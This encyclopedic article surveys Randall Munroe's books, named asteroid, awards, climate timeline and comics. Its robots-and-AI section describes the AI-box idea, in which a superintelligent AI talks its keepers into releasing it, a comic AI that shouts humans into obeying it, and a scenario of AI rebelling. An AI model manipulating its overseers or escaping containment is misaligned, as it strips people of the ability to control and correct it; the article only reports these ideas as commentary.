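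Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published the book *What If?* on 2 September 2014. Munroe revised some of his favourite answers from the blog and added questions he had put aside because he wanted to spend more time on them. According to the jacket, 51% of the questions were new, but by another count only nineteen of the more than fifty answers were. He also printed some questions he preferred not to answer, including how cold your teeth would have to be for hot coffee to shatter them. In the first printing, some formulas had square boxes in place of the Greek letter delta. The book was first on The New York Times's combined print and e-book nonfiction best-seller list dated 21 September.

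### Thing Explainer and the thousand words

Munroe's next book grew out of a single comic. While playing Kerbal Space Program, a rocket-building game, he gave his designs silly names such as "Skyboat" and wondered whether he could explain a real rocket that way. In November 2012 he published "Up Goer Five", a diagram of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, with every part labelled using only the thousand most common English words. "Thousand" is not one of them, so he had to write "ten hundred". He called the lunar module the "part that flies down to the other world with two people inside" and helium the "kind of air that makes your voice funny".

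To keep to the rule, Munroe wrote a program that flagged words outside the list as he typed. Others soon built similar programs. In *The Space Computer and the Beautiful Worlds*, Bill Dunford (2013) described scientists using Theo Sanderson's Up-Goer Five Text Editor to write about their own fields. In *Up Goer Five Semantics*, the linguist Kai von Fintel tried it on the abstract of a talk. He also found a laboratory studying smell in fruit flies that described its aim as learning "how little animals with six legs smell things".

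*Thing Explainer* (2015) applies the thousand-word rule to a large-format book of diagrams, in which data centres are "computer buildings" and cells are "little bags of water you're made of". The thousand most common words vary with the kind of writing or speech counted, so Munroe combined several counts into one list, as he explained on the xkcd blog in a post collected with *A puzzle for the UK*. He usually treated forms such as "kick" and "kicked" as one word, so the book uses more than a thousand words if each form is counted separately. The list also partly reflects his own judgment of what sounds familiar.

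Bill Gates called *Thing Explainer* a brilliant concept and wrote, "If you can't explain something simply, you don't really understand it". American Scientist's *Names, Simplified* (2015) compared it to a mix of *The Way Things Work*, simple-English Wikipedia and dry humour. Scientific American's reviewer, in *Everyone but Me Loves Thing Explainer*, had thought the book silly and predicted that it would vanish without trace, and could not understand why it did not.

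The rule makes some labels clearer than others. "Part that falls off first" is clearer to a newcomer than "first stage" because it describes what the part does. But Munroe identifies kerosene as the stuff people burned in lights before houses had power, and hydrogen as the air that once burned "a big sky bag". These labels are riddles that are fun to solve for readers who already know about oil lamps and the airship *Hindenburg*, but other readers learn little from them.

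When the comic came out, Popular Science (2012) complained that it missed "the interesting nuance", and this lack of nuance seems to have misled the magazine's own writer. Munroe had written that the oxygen tank once had "a *very* big problem", meaning the explosion on Apollo 13. The writer apparently first took this to mean the fire that killed three astronauts on Apollo 1, then corrected the mistake. GBH's *Why Not Say It Simply?* (2012) defended the comic on the ground that people need words that "make personal sense" to them. That is a good reason to use plain words, but Munroe's wording could still describe either accident.

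Reviewers of *Thing Explainer* ran into the same difficulty. Stephen Shankland of CNET found it fun for people who like puzzles and annoying for people who just want to learn. Naomi Alderman, in The Guardian, admired sentences of "startling clarity" but said others felt like a cryptic crossword. A reader named alexwlchan, who gave it four stars out of five, kept having to "decode" the simple words to get a term to look up. This is the most serious objection, since a curious reader needs a thing's name to find out more about it. Gates's maxim does not resolve this problem. Writing without technical terms may well test whether the author understands the subject, but the reader still has to learn those terms.

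Peter Gleick, a scientist who reviewed *Thing Explainer* for The Huffington Post, thought teachers could learn from it and called Munroe's description of the colour of light one of the best he had seen. A language teacher commenting on the xkcd blog had already found a classroom use for "Up Goer Five", which was to show students how to express an idea when they do not know the word for it. From 2016, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which also sells school textbooks, put drawings from the book and some new ones by Munroe into its high school chemistry, biology and physics textbooks. A textbook is probably the best place for the drawings, because the surrounding chapter can supply the technical terms.

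### How To

In the What If? series, Munroe looks for serious answers to readers' absurd questions. In *How To* (2019), he starts instead with ordinary tasks, such as moving house, crossing a river or charging a phone, and looks for inadvisable ways to do them. One of his suggestions for moving is to carry the whole house by helicopter.

Munroe told his audience at New York Comic Con that the book began as a collection of bad ideas, but that "You can never tell whether an idea is good or not, for sure". AIPT reported that his example was the Curiosity rover's landing on Mars. The rover was too heavy for airbags, and a parachute could not slow it enough in the thin atmosphere, so engineers proposed lowering it on cables from a hovering "skycrane". The idea sounded terrible to everyone, but nobody could find a specific reason it would fail, and it worked. Leaded petrol and CFCs, the chemicals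 that damage the ozone layer, seemed like good ideas but turned out to be bad ones. Both did their jobs well, and both came from the same inventor.

For a chapter on emergency landings, Munroe interviewed Chris Hadfield, a Canadian astronaut and former test pilot. He ordered his questions from least to most ridiculous to get through as many as possible before Hadfield lost patience. To Munroe's surprise, Hadfield had already thought about them. When Munroe asked which crop to aim for in a forced landing on farmland, Hadfield went through several and gave the best time of year to land on each. He knew that pilots had matched speeds with trains and flatbed trucks. He had once been a ski instructor, so he also had some authority when he ruled out landing on a ski jump.

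Munroe also wanted to know whether a tennis player could bring down a drone. He asked Serena Williams, whose husband, Ohanian, had published his first book. Ohanian hovered the drone just above the net, and Williams hit it on her third try. A test with one player and a hovering target shows little about whether tennis could work as a defence against drones, but most of Munroe's scenarios get less testing than that.

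Munroe left out one of the most useful questions he looked into, how to dry a phone that has fallen into water, because he couldn't find a reliable answer and didn't want to give bad advice. People drop phones in water every day, and some would have followed his advice, whereas nobody is likely to be harmed by following his instructions for building a lava moat. A reader had already worried about the mammogram figure on the radiation chart for a similar reason.

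### What If? 2 and the anniversary edition

*What If? 2* (2022) returned to readers' questions, with 64 long answers and dozens of short ones. Munroe told TED that he especially likes questions where he thinks he knows the answer and then begins to doubt it. For example, someone asked what would happen if you stood on Old Faithful, the geyser in Yellowstone National Park, as it erupted. He assumed you would die, then wondered whether the water was hot when it came out. It is, and it could throw a person higher than the water itself rises, because air slows spray much more quickly than it slows a solid body. But he found no record of anyone killed by Old Faithful. The greater danger is the ground around it, where a thin mineral crust can hide a pool of boiling water.

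Another question came from a lawyer. In 2014 somebody sued Au Bon Pain, an American bakery chain, for two undecillion dollars, which is a 2 followed by 36 zeros. A judge threw the case out, but the lawyer wanted to know what would happen if the company had to pay. Munroe wrote the number out in full and put other amounts underneath it for comparison. He concluded that Au Bon Pain could conquer the planet and put everyone to work until the last stars died without paying off a noticeable fraction of the bill. A rough calculation supports this. The world economy produces about 10¹⁴ dollars' worth of goods and services a year, and the last stars should burn out in about 10¹⁴ years. Total output over that time would be about 10²⁸ dollars, or one dollar for every 200 million owed.

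Adults often send Munroe scenarios designed to be as destructive as possible, such as a nuclear bomb on a train that hits a volcano at nearly the speed of light. He finds that simple questions from children can lead to more destructive scenarios. One girl wanted a building a billion storeys high. At three metres a storey, it would reach almost eight times as far as the Moon. It could not stand, and pieces would fall into the atmosphere all around the planet, whereas the volcano scenario would be bad only for people nearby.

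For the tenth anniversary of the first *What If?* book, Munroe revised it and added notes and illustrations in a second colour. The new edition came out in Britain on 14 November 2024 and in the United States, from HarperCollins, on 26 November. The *what if?* page on xkcd describes the original as a "million-copy bestseller". The book was on the New York Times bestseller list, but the million figure comes from advertising copy, and the page gives no sales figures to support it.

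## Honours, public positions and recent work

In July 2013 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the body that approves astronomical names, officially named an asteroid after Munroe. Two xkcd readers, Lewis Hulbert and Jordan Zhu, had noticed that the IAU was taking suggestions and proposed his name for an object then known as (4942) 1987 DU6. In *Asteroid 4942 Munroe*, a post on the xkcd blog that September, Munroe (2013) wrote that he had spent the weekend telling people about the asteroid, probably including some who didn't want to listen.

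The old provisional designation records when the Belgian astronomer Henri Debehogne found the asteroid from an observatory in Chile. The D stands for the second half of February, and U6 makes it the 170th object on the list for that half-month. An asteroid usually gets a permanent number after astronomers have observed it well at four oppositions, the times when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. According to the Minor Planet Center's *How Are Minor Planets Named?*, the discoverer then has ten years to suggest a name, with a short citation giving the reasons. An IAU working group judges the proposal, and nobody can buy a name.

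RocketSTEM's *Special Topic* explains that anyone can propose a name for an asteroid after ten years, which is presumably how two xkcd readers were able to propose one for 4942. They would have had little trouble meeting the rules Merlin listed in a guide to the process. A name could have no more than 16 characters and could not be offensive, and politicians and soldiers had to wait 100 years.

### How much damage the asteroid could do

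Munroe's first thought was to check whether the asteroid named after him, 4942 Munroe, could threaten the Earth. He estimated that it was 6 to 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, and was delighted that it was big enough to cause a mass extinction. The claim later appeared in his official biography. Hachette New Zealand writes that the asteroid could "cause mass extinction if it ever hits a planet like Earth". By 2026, the biography at the bookshop Linden Tree Books used the milder phrase "widespread devastation".

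The newer wording is closer to the truth, because the asteroid is probably much smaller than Munroe thought. He wrote that he had worked from its "albedo (brightness)", but these are different things. Albedo is the share of light that a surface reflects, and a small shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. Astronomers use the formula

*D* = (1329 km / √*p*) × 10^(−*H*/5)

where *D* is the diameter, *p* the albedo and *H* the absolute magnitude, a measure of brightness at a standard distance. If *H* is 13.0, an albedo of 0.30 gives a diameter of 6 kilometres and an albedo of 0.11 gives 10. Both albedos are ordinary for asteroids, so Munroe's range was reasonable for someone who had only the brightness. The astronomer Phil Plait, in Syfy's *Asteroid xkcd*, also judged from the brightness and put it at very roughly 10 kilometres at most.

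NASA's WISE space telescope had already provided a better measurement by observing the asteroid's heat in infrared, which depends much less on how shiny the asteroid is. MP3C's *Munroe*, an entry in an asteroid catalogue, gives the resulting diameter, published in 2011, as 3.45 kilometres, with an uncertainty of 0.14 kilometres. The corresponding albedo is 0.936, which would make the asteroid as white as fresh snow. That albedo is suspect, but the diameter may still be right. The catalogue now lists a fainter absolute magnitude, 13.68, and using it in the formula with the same diameter lowers the albedo to about 0.5, which is high but not unheard of.

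The energy of an impact follows from the diameter. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) assumes a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre and a speed of 20 kilometres per second. A sphere 3.45 kilometres across then has a mass of

(π/6) × 2,500 kg/m³ × (3,450 m)³ ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³ kg

and a kinetic energy of

½ × 5.4 × 10¹³ kg × (20,000 m/s)² ≈ 1.1 × 10²² joules

This is about 2.6 million megatons of TNT, or about 640,000 of Munroe's relativistic baseballs. The other rows of the table give the council's own approximate figures.

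| Diameter | Energy (megatons) | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 100,000 | Possible global catastrophe |
| 3.45 km (4942 Munroe) | 2.6 million | Between the rows above and below |
| 5 km | 10 million | Above the threshold for global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million | Mass extinction |

Impact energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so a 10-kilometre asteroid would hit with 24 times the energy of 4942 Munroe. Even if 4942 Munroe were twice as dense as the calculation assumes, it would hit with far less energy than the larger asteroid. "Widespread devastation" is, if anything, too mild, because the council cites research suggesting that asteroids 2 to 3 kilometres across could do global damage by starting firestorms with falling debris or by changing the climate.

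None of this will happen soon. The asteroid orbits in the inner main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, and even at its closest to the Sun it is 1.9 times as far out as the Earth. On their present orbits, the two never come within about 130 million kilometres of each other.

Munroe also wrote that a person who tripped there would take a minute to hit the ground, could go into orbit at jogging speed, and might escape with a good jump. At the smaller size, and with the same density, gravity is about one eight-thousandth of the Earth's. Something dropped from head height would take a little under a minute to land. A brisk walk would be fast enough for orbit. Almost anyone could jump fast enough to escape, since that would take about 2 metres per second, the speed of a jump that lifts you 21 centimetres on Earth.

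### The Hugo Awards

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, who vote for the Hugo Awards, nominated Munroe for Best Fan Artist in 2011 and 2012. He had been living off his drawings for about five years by then, but the category covers work that appears in amateur or other non-professional outlets, and a free website could evidently count. He did not win either time. In 2014 he won Best Graphic Story, a category for comics, with "Time". The Hachette biography mentions three Hugo nominations but not that he won on the third, although it also lists *Thing Explainer*, which came out a year after the award.

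### Climate and the temperature timeline

In an interview, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2024), an American advocacy group, asked Munroe why he was concerned. He first mentioned the unimaginable scope of time and space, then turned to climate change. He said he spends a lot of time worrying about it, and looks up the daily carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and how quickly people are adopting solar power. But he has no patience with fatalism, because he doesn't think it helps. He admires the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe for treating climate change as a problem people are already making progress on, and the xkcd site links to her.

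His main public statement on the subject is "Earth Temperature Timeline", a chart from 12 September 2016. According to explain xkcd's *1732*, it runs down the page from 20,000 BCE to 2016 and ends with three projections for the rest of this century that depend on what people do about emissions. A line shows the Earth's average temperature, and the reader scrolls through the end of the ice age and all of recorded history to reach the present. The line drifts for most of the chart, then bends sharply to the right at the very bottom.

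Munroe listed his sources down the side of xkcd's *Earth Temperature Timeline* (2016), as its transcript shows. In *Climate Monday*, the climate scientist Crawford identified them for students at the College of Wooster and called Munroe diligent about research. Three of the sources are peer-reviewed reconstructions of past climates. Shakun and colleagues covered the warming at the end of the ice age, Marcott and colleagues covered the past 11,300 years, and Annan and Hargreaves reconstructed the temperature at the coldest point. The thermometer readings came from HadCRUT4, a record produced partly by Britain's Met Office, and Munroe also drew on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

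The bend represents warming roughly 25 times as fast as at the end of the ice age. The Earth warmed by about 4°C over some 10,000 years then, an average of 0.04°C a century, and by about 1°C in the century before 2016.

The two ends of the chart's line come from different kinds of evidence. Thermometers record every year, whereas sediments and ice blur temperatures over centuries, so the old part of the line would look smooth even if the real temperature had varied sharply. Munroe anticipated this objection in a note on the chart, where he acknowledges that the reconstructions could miss a warm or cold spell if it was small or brief enough. This limitation only slightly weakens his argument, because a spike like the present one would have had to reverse quickly to vanish from the record, and much of the carbon dioxide behind today's warming will stay in the air for centuries.

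Scientific American's *One Simple Comic Explains Climate Change* argued that the chart refuted the old objection that the climate has changed before. Munroe told the Union of Concerned Scientists that he made it because he had not seen the history illustrated that way. He feels the urge to lecture as much as anyone, and once drew a comic about being unable to leave the computer while somebody on the internet is wrong. But people dislike being lectured, so he tries to show them what worries him and let them decide how to feel. Some readers wrote to ask whether the timeline was true because it seemed really bad, and he agreed that it did.

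Munroe did not hold back entirely in the chart's title text, where somebody who has set your car on fire tells you that your car's temperature has changed before. The joke is quite good, but it mocks people he might have hoped to persuade. Readers who only scroll through the chart don't see it.

Munroe's model for a picture that helps to change policy is the map of the ozone hole, which shows a vivid blot over the southern end of the globe. He recalled that governments then passed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals responsible, in the 1990s, but they actually signed it in 1987 and tightened it in the following decade. Carbon dioxide is harder to draw because it leaves no hole, and it comes from far more of the economy than the chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators did.

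### What people do not know

In the 2012 strip "Ten Thousand", Munroe explained why he tries not to make fun of people for admitting ignorance. He estimated that if everyone in the United States hears a fact by the age of 30, an average of roughly 10,000 people there hear it for the first time each day, so it is normal not to know it yet. He based this on the country's birth rate of about 4 million people a year. He also said that if he laughs at people, they will stop telling him when something is new to them, and he will miss the fun of showing it to them.

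The same concern guides how Munroe tries to write. He told the Union of Concerned Scientists that it is hard to remember what it was like not to know something, and hard to simplify without talking down to people. He therefore writes for himself as he was before he understood the subject, which probably explains why his answers so often include the wrong turns. This approach is less helpful for readers without a physics background, because Munroe had usually studied physics before he took up the subject.

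Munroe sometimes discovers that he doesn't know something quite ordinary. For the first *What If?* book, he tried to work out how far a steak would have to fall to land cooked. He told the physicist Sean Carroll that he started from the temperature of air compressed in front of a falling object, then searched for papers on how heat moves through flesh. After some struggle, he closed the physics tabs and opened a cookbook. Cooks already had a name for the result, Pittsburgh rare, which means seared outside and raw in the middle.

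Munroe had fact-checkers to catch errors in *How To* before it was printed. For the chapter on lava moats, he drew up a nutrition label for a one-kilogram serving of lava. A checker replied that it all looked good except for the magnesium, which was higher than in any lava the checker had found. Munroe looked again, decided he must have started from an unusually magnesium-rich lava, and changed the figure.

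He also thinks popular science misleads people about what remains to be discovered. The books he read as a child presented the great open questions as matters for string theorists and particle accelerators. He was delighted to learn later that scientists do not know how lightning starts in clouds, have no good models of how sand flows, and had only recently come to understand why ice is slippery. He said the explanation most people hear for ice's slipperiness is wrong.

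### Robots and artificial intelligence

Munroe's remarks about machines span more than a decade, and most are jokes. The earliest is from February 2007, when he told Physics World that he would like to study how humour works. As a rule of thumb, he doubted that anyone properly understands a human ability until a programmer can reproduce it, and making people laugh was the one thing "we can't do algorithmically yet". As of 2026, language models can write jokes that make people laugh, but they learned to do so from human examples, so we still lack the theory of humour that Munroe wanted.

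At the start of August 2012, Munroe answered a reader's question on the *What If?* blog about how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. In *Robot Apocalypse*, he said he was not an expert but listed his experience, which besides NASA included school robotics competitions, home-made underwater vehicles and programs that fought each other in virtual tournaments. It had left him unafraid, and he wrote that "robots never, ever work right." He predicted that the uprising would end quickly because the robots would break down or get stuck against walls. Smithsonian Magazine quoted this prediction in *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse*.

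Munroe had practical reasons for doubting that a robot uprising would succeed. To leave a laboratory, a robot needs a limb that can turn a doorknob, unless someone has left the door open, and it then has to get over the rubber strip on the threshold. Boing Boing's *Howto survive a robot uprising* (2012) quotes his forecast that most of the surviving robots would turn up hours later in nearby bathrooms, attacking a paper towel dispenser that they had mistaken for a human overlord. According to the extract in io9's *This is how a real robot uprising would play out*, people don't appreciate how hard it is to keep your footing on heaps of skulls, which robots in films stride across. This view fits his experience with his own robot, which used to drive into walls. He made an exception for nuclear weapons because they do not need to get through a door.

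Munroe's answer described the robots of 2012 and is now dated. In 2026, legged robots can open doors and climb stairs, and humanoid robots have begun to handle parts in factories, though they still fail often, as the robots he described did.

The xkcd comic "AI-Box Experiment", published on 21 November 2014, is about containing superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Some people have proposed keeping such an AI in a "box", a secure computer from which it can talk to people but not reach the internet. The counter-argument is that it could persuade someone to let it out. In the comic, a character explains this in front of such a box, saying that a superintelligent AI "can convince anyone of anything". His companion, who wears a black hat, opens the box. A glowing ball floats out and complains that it liked the box. When the man in the black hat refuses to put it back, it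 shouts at the two men until they give in. The joke reverses the usual fear, since the AI wants to be in the box, but it still fits the counter-argument, because the AI gets the humans to do what it wants.

The title text, reproduced in explain xkcd's *1450*, mocks Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Munroe says he is working on an AI that will eternally torment those who failed to make fun of the people who believe this. He evidently applies his rule against mockery to people who don't know something, but not to people who have thought about it and reached a conclusion he finds silly.

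He was more serious in "Robot Future", published on 16 March 2018. The strip is a timeline on which AI first becomes advanced enough to control unstoppable swarms of killer robots, and later becomes self-aware and rebels. In the transcript of xkcd's *Robot Future* (2018), Munroe labels the time between these events "the part I'm worried about" and the time after the rebellion as the part that lots of people seem to worry about. In the title text, given in explain xkcd's *1968*, he adds that flying robots already kill people, and that he worries less about how powerful machines are than about "who the machines give power to". He made the same point in the title text of xkcd's *Robots*, advising readers to be nervous about the people with the resources to build robots.

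If the events come in that order, the danger from the swarms' owners does come sooner, and drones had made it real well before 2018. That doesn't make the later danger unimportant. The timeline also assumes that the robots obey their owners until they become self-aware. A machine could do serious harm by pursuing a badly specified goal without being aware of anything, and Munroe's two intervals don't cover that case.

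### Current work

In November 2019 Munroe began "Good Question", a monthly column in The New York Times in which he answered readers' questions in the style of the *What If?* blog. In August 2023 he opened a YouTube channel, xkcd's What If?, and on 29 November he posted its first video, animated in the style of the comic. The videos cover questions from the books. One that he has advertised on the blog is about what would happen if everything except the Earth were antimatter.

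In 2024 Munroe was still annotating his old answers, this time for the anniversary edition of *What If?*. He told the Union of Concerned Scientists that he had multiplied many of the quantities by ten and written the results in the margins. Often the result was similar destruction, "except much more so", but sometimes something different happened. He also reported on readers who had tested his ideas, and on one questioner who had become a musician and whose concerts he had attended.

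xkcd still appears three times a week. The latest comic in late November 2026 was number 3330, *Tiny Squirrels*. Its title text parodies a well-known problem in physics by applying it to squirrels. Some theories predict that empty space holds an enormous amount of energy, but astronomers observe very little, and physicists have trouble making the terms in their equations cancel.

The number reflects how regularly he has published. Thirteen drawings on 30 September 2005 and three a week after that would come to about 3,325 by late November 2026. He skipped some days in the early years but also had weeks with a strip every weekday, and the two have roughly evened out. There is no comic number 404, because 404 is the web's error code for a missing page. According to a banner on the site, the xkcd store is back, with shirts, stickers and posters.

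Munroe's newest book is *The Best American Science and Nature Writing 2026*, a volume of an annual anthology, which he guest-edited with Jaime Green as series editor. Mariner Books published it on 20 October 2026. It has twenty pieces from the previous year, by writers including Rivka Galchen, Sabrina Imbler and Rachel Aviv. Their subjects include water shortages in Pakistan, a medical device for vertigo, and the politics of cleaning up after the 2025 fires in Los Angeles. In a passage that the publisher quotes on NetGalley's *The Best American Science and Nature Writing 2026* (2026), a page for reviewers, Munroe says he preferred articles that not only told people facts but also explained "why we knew those facts, and why we cared".
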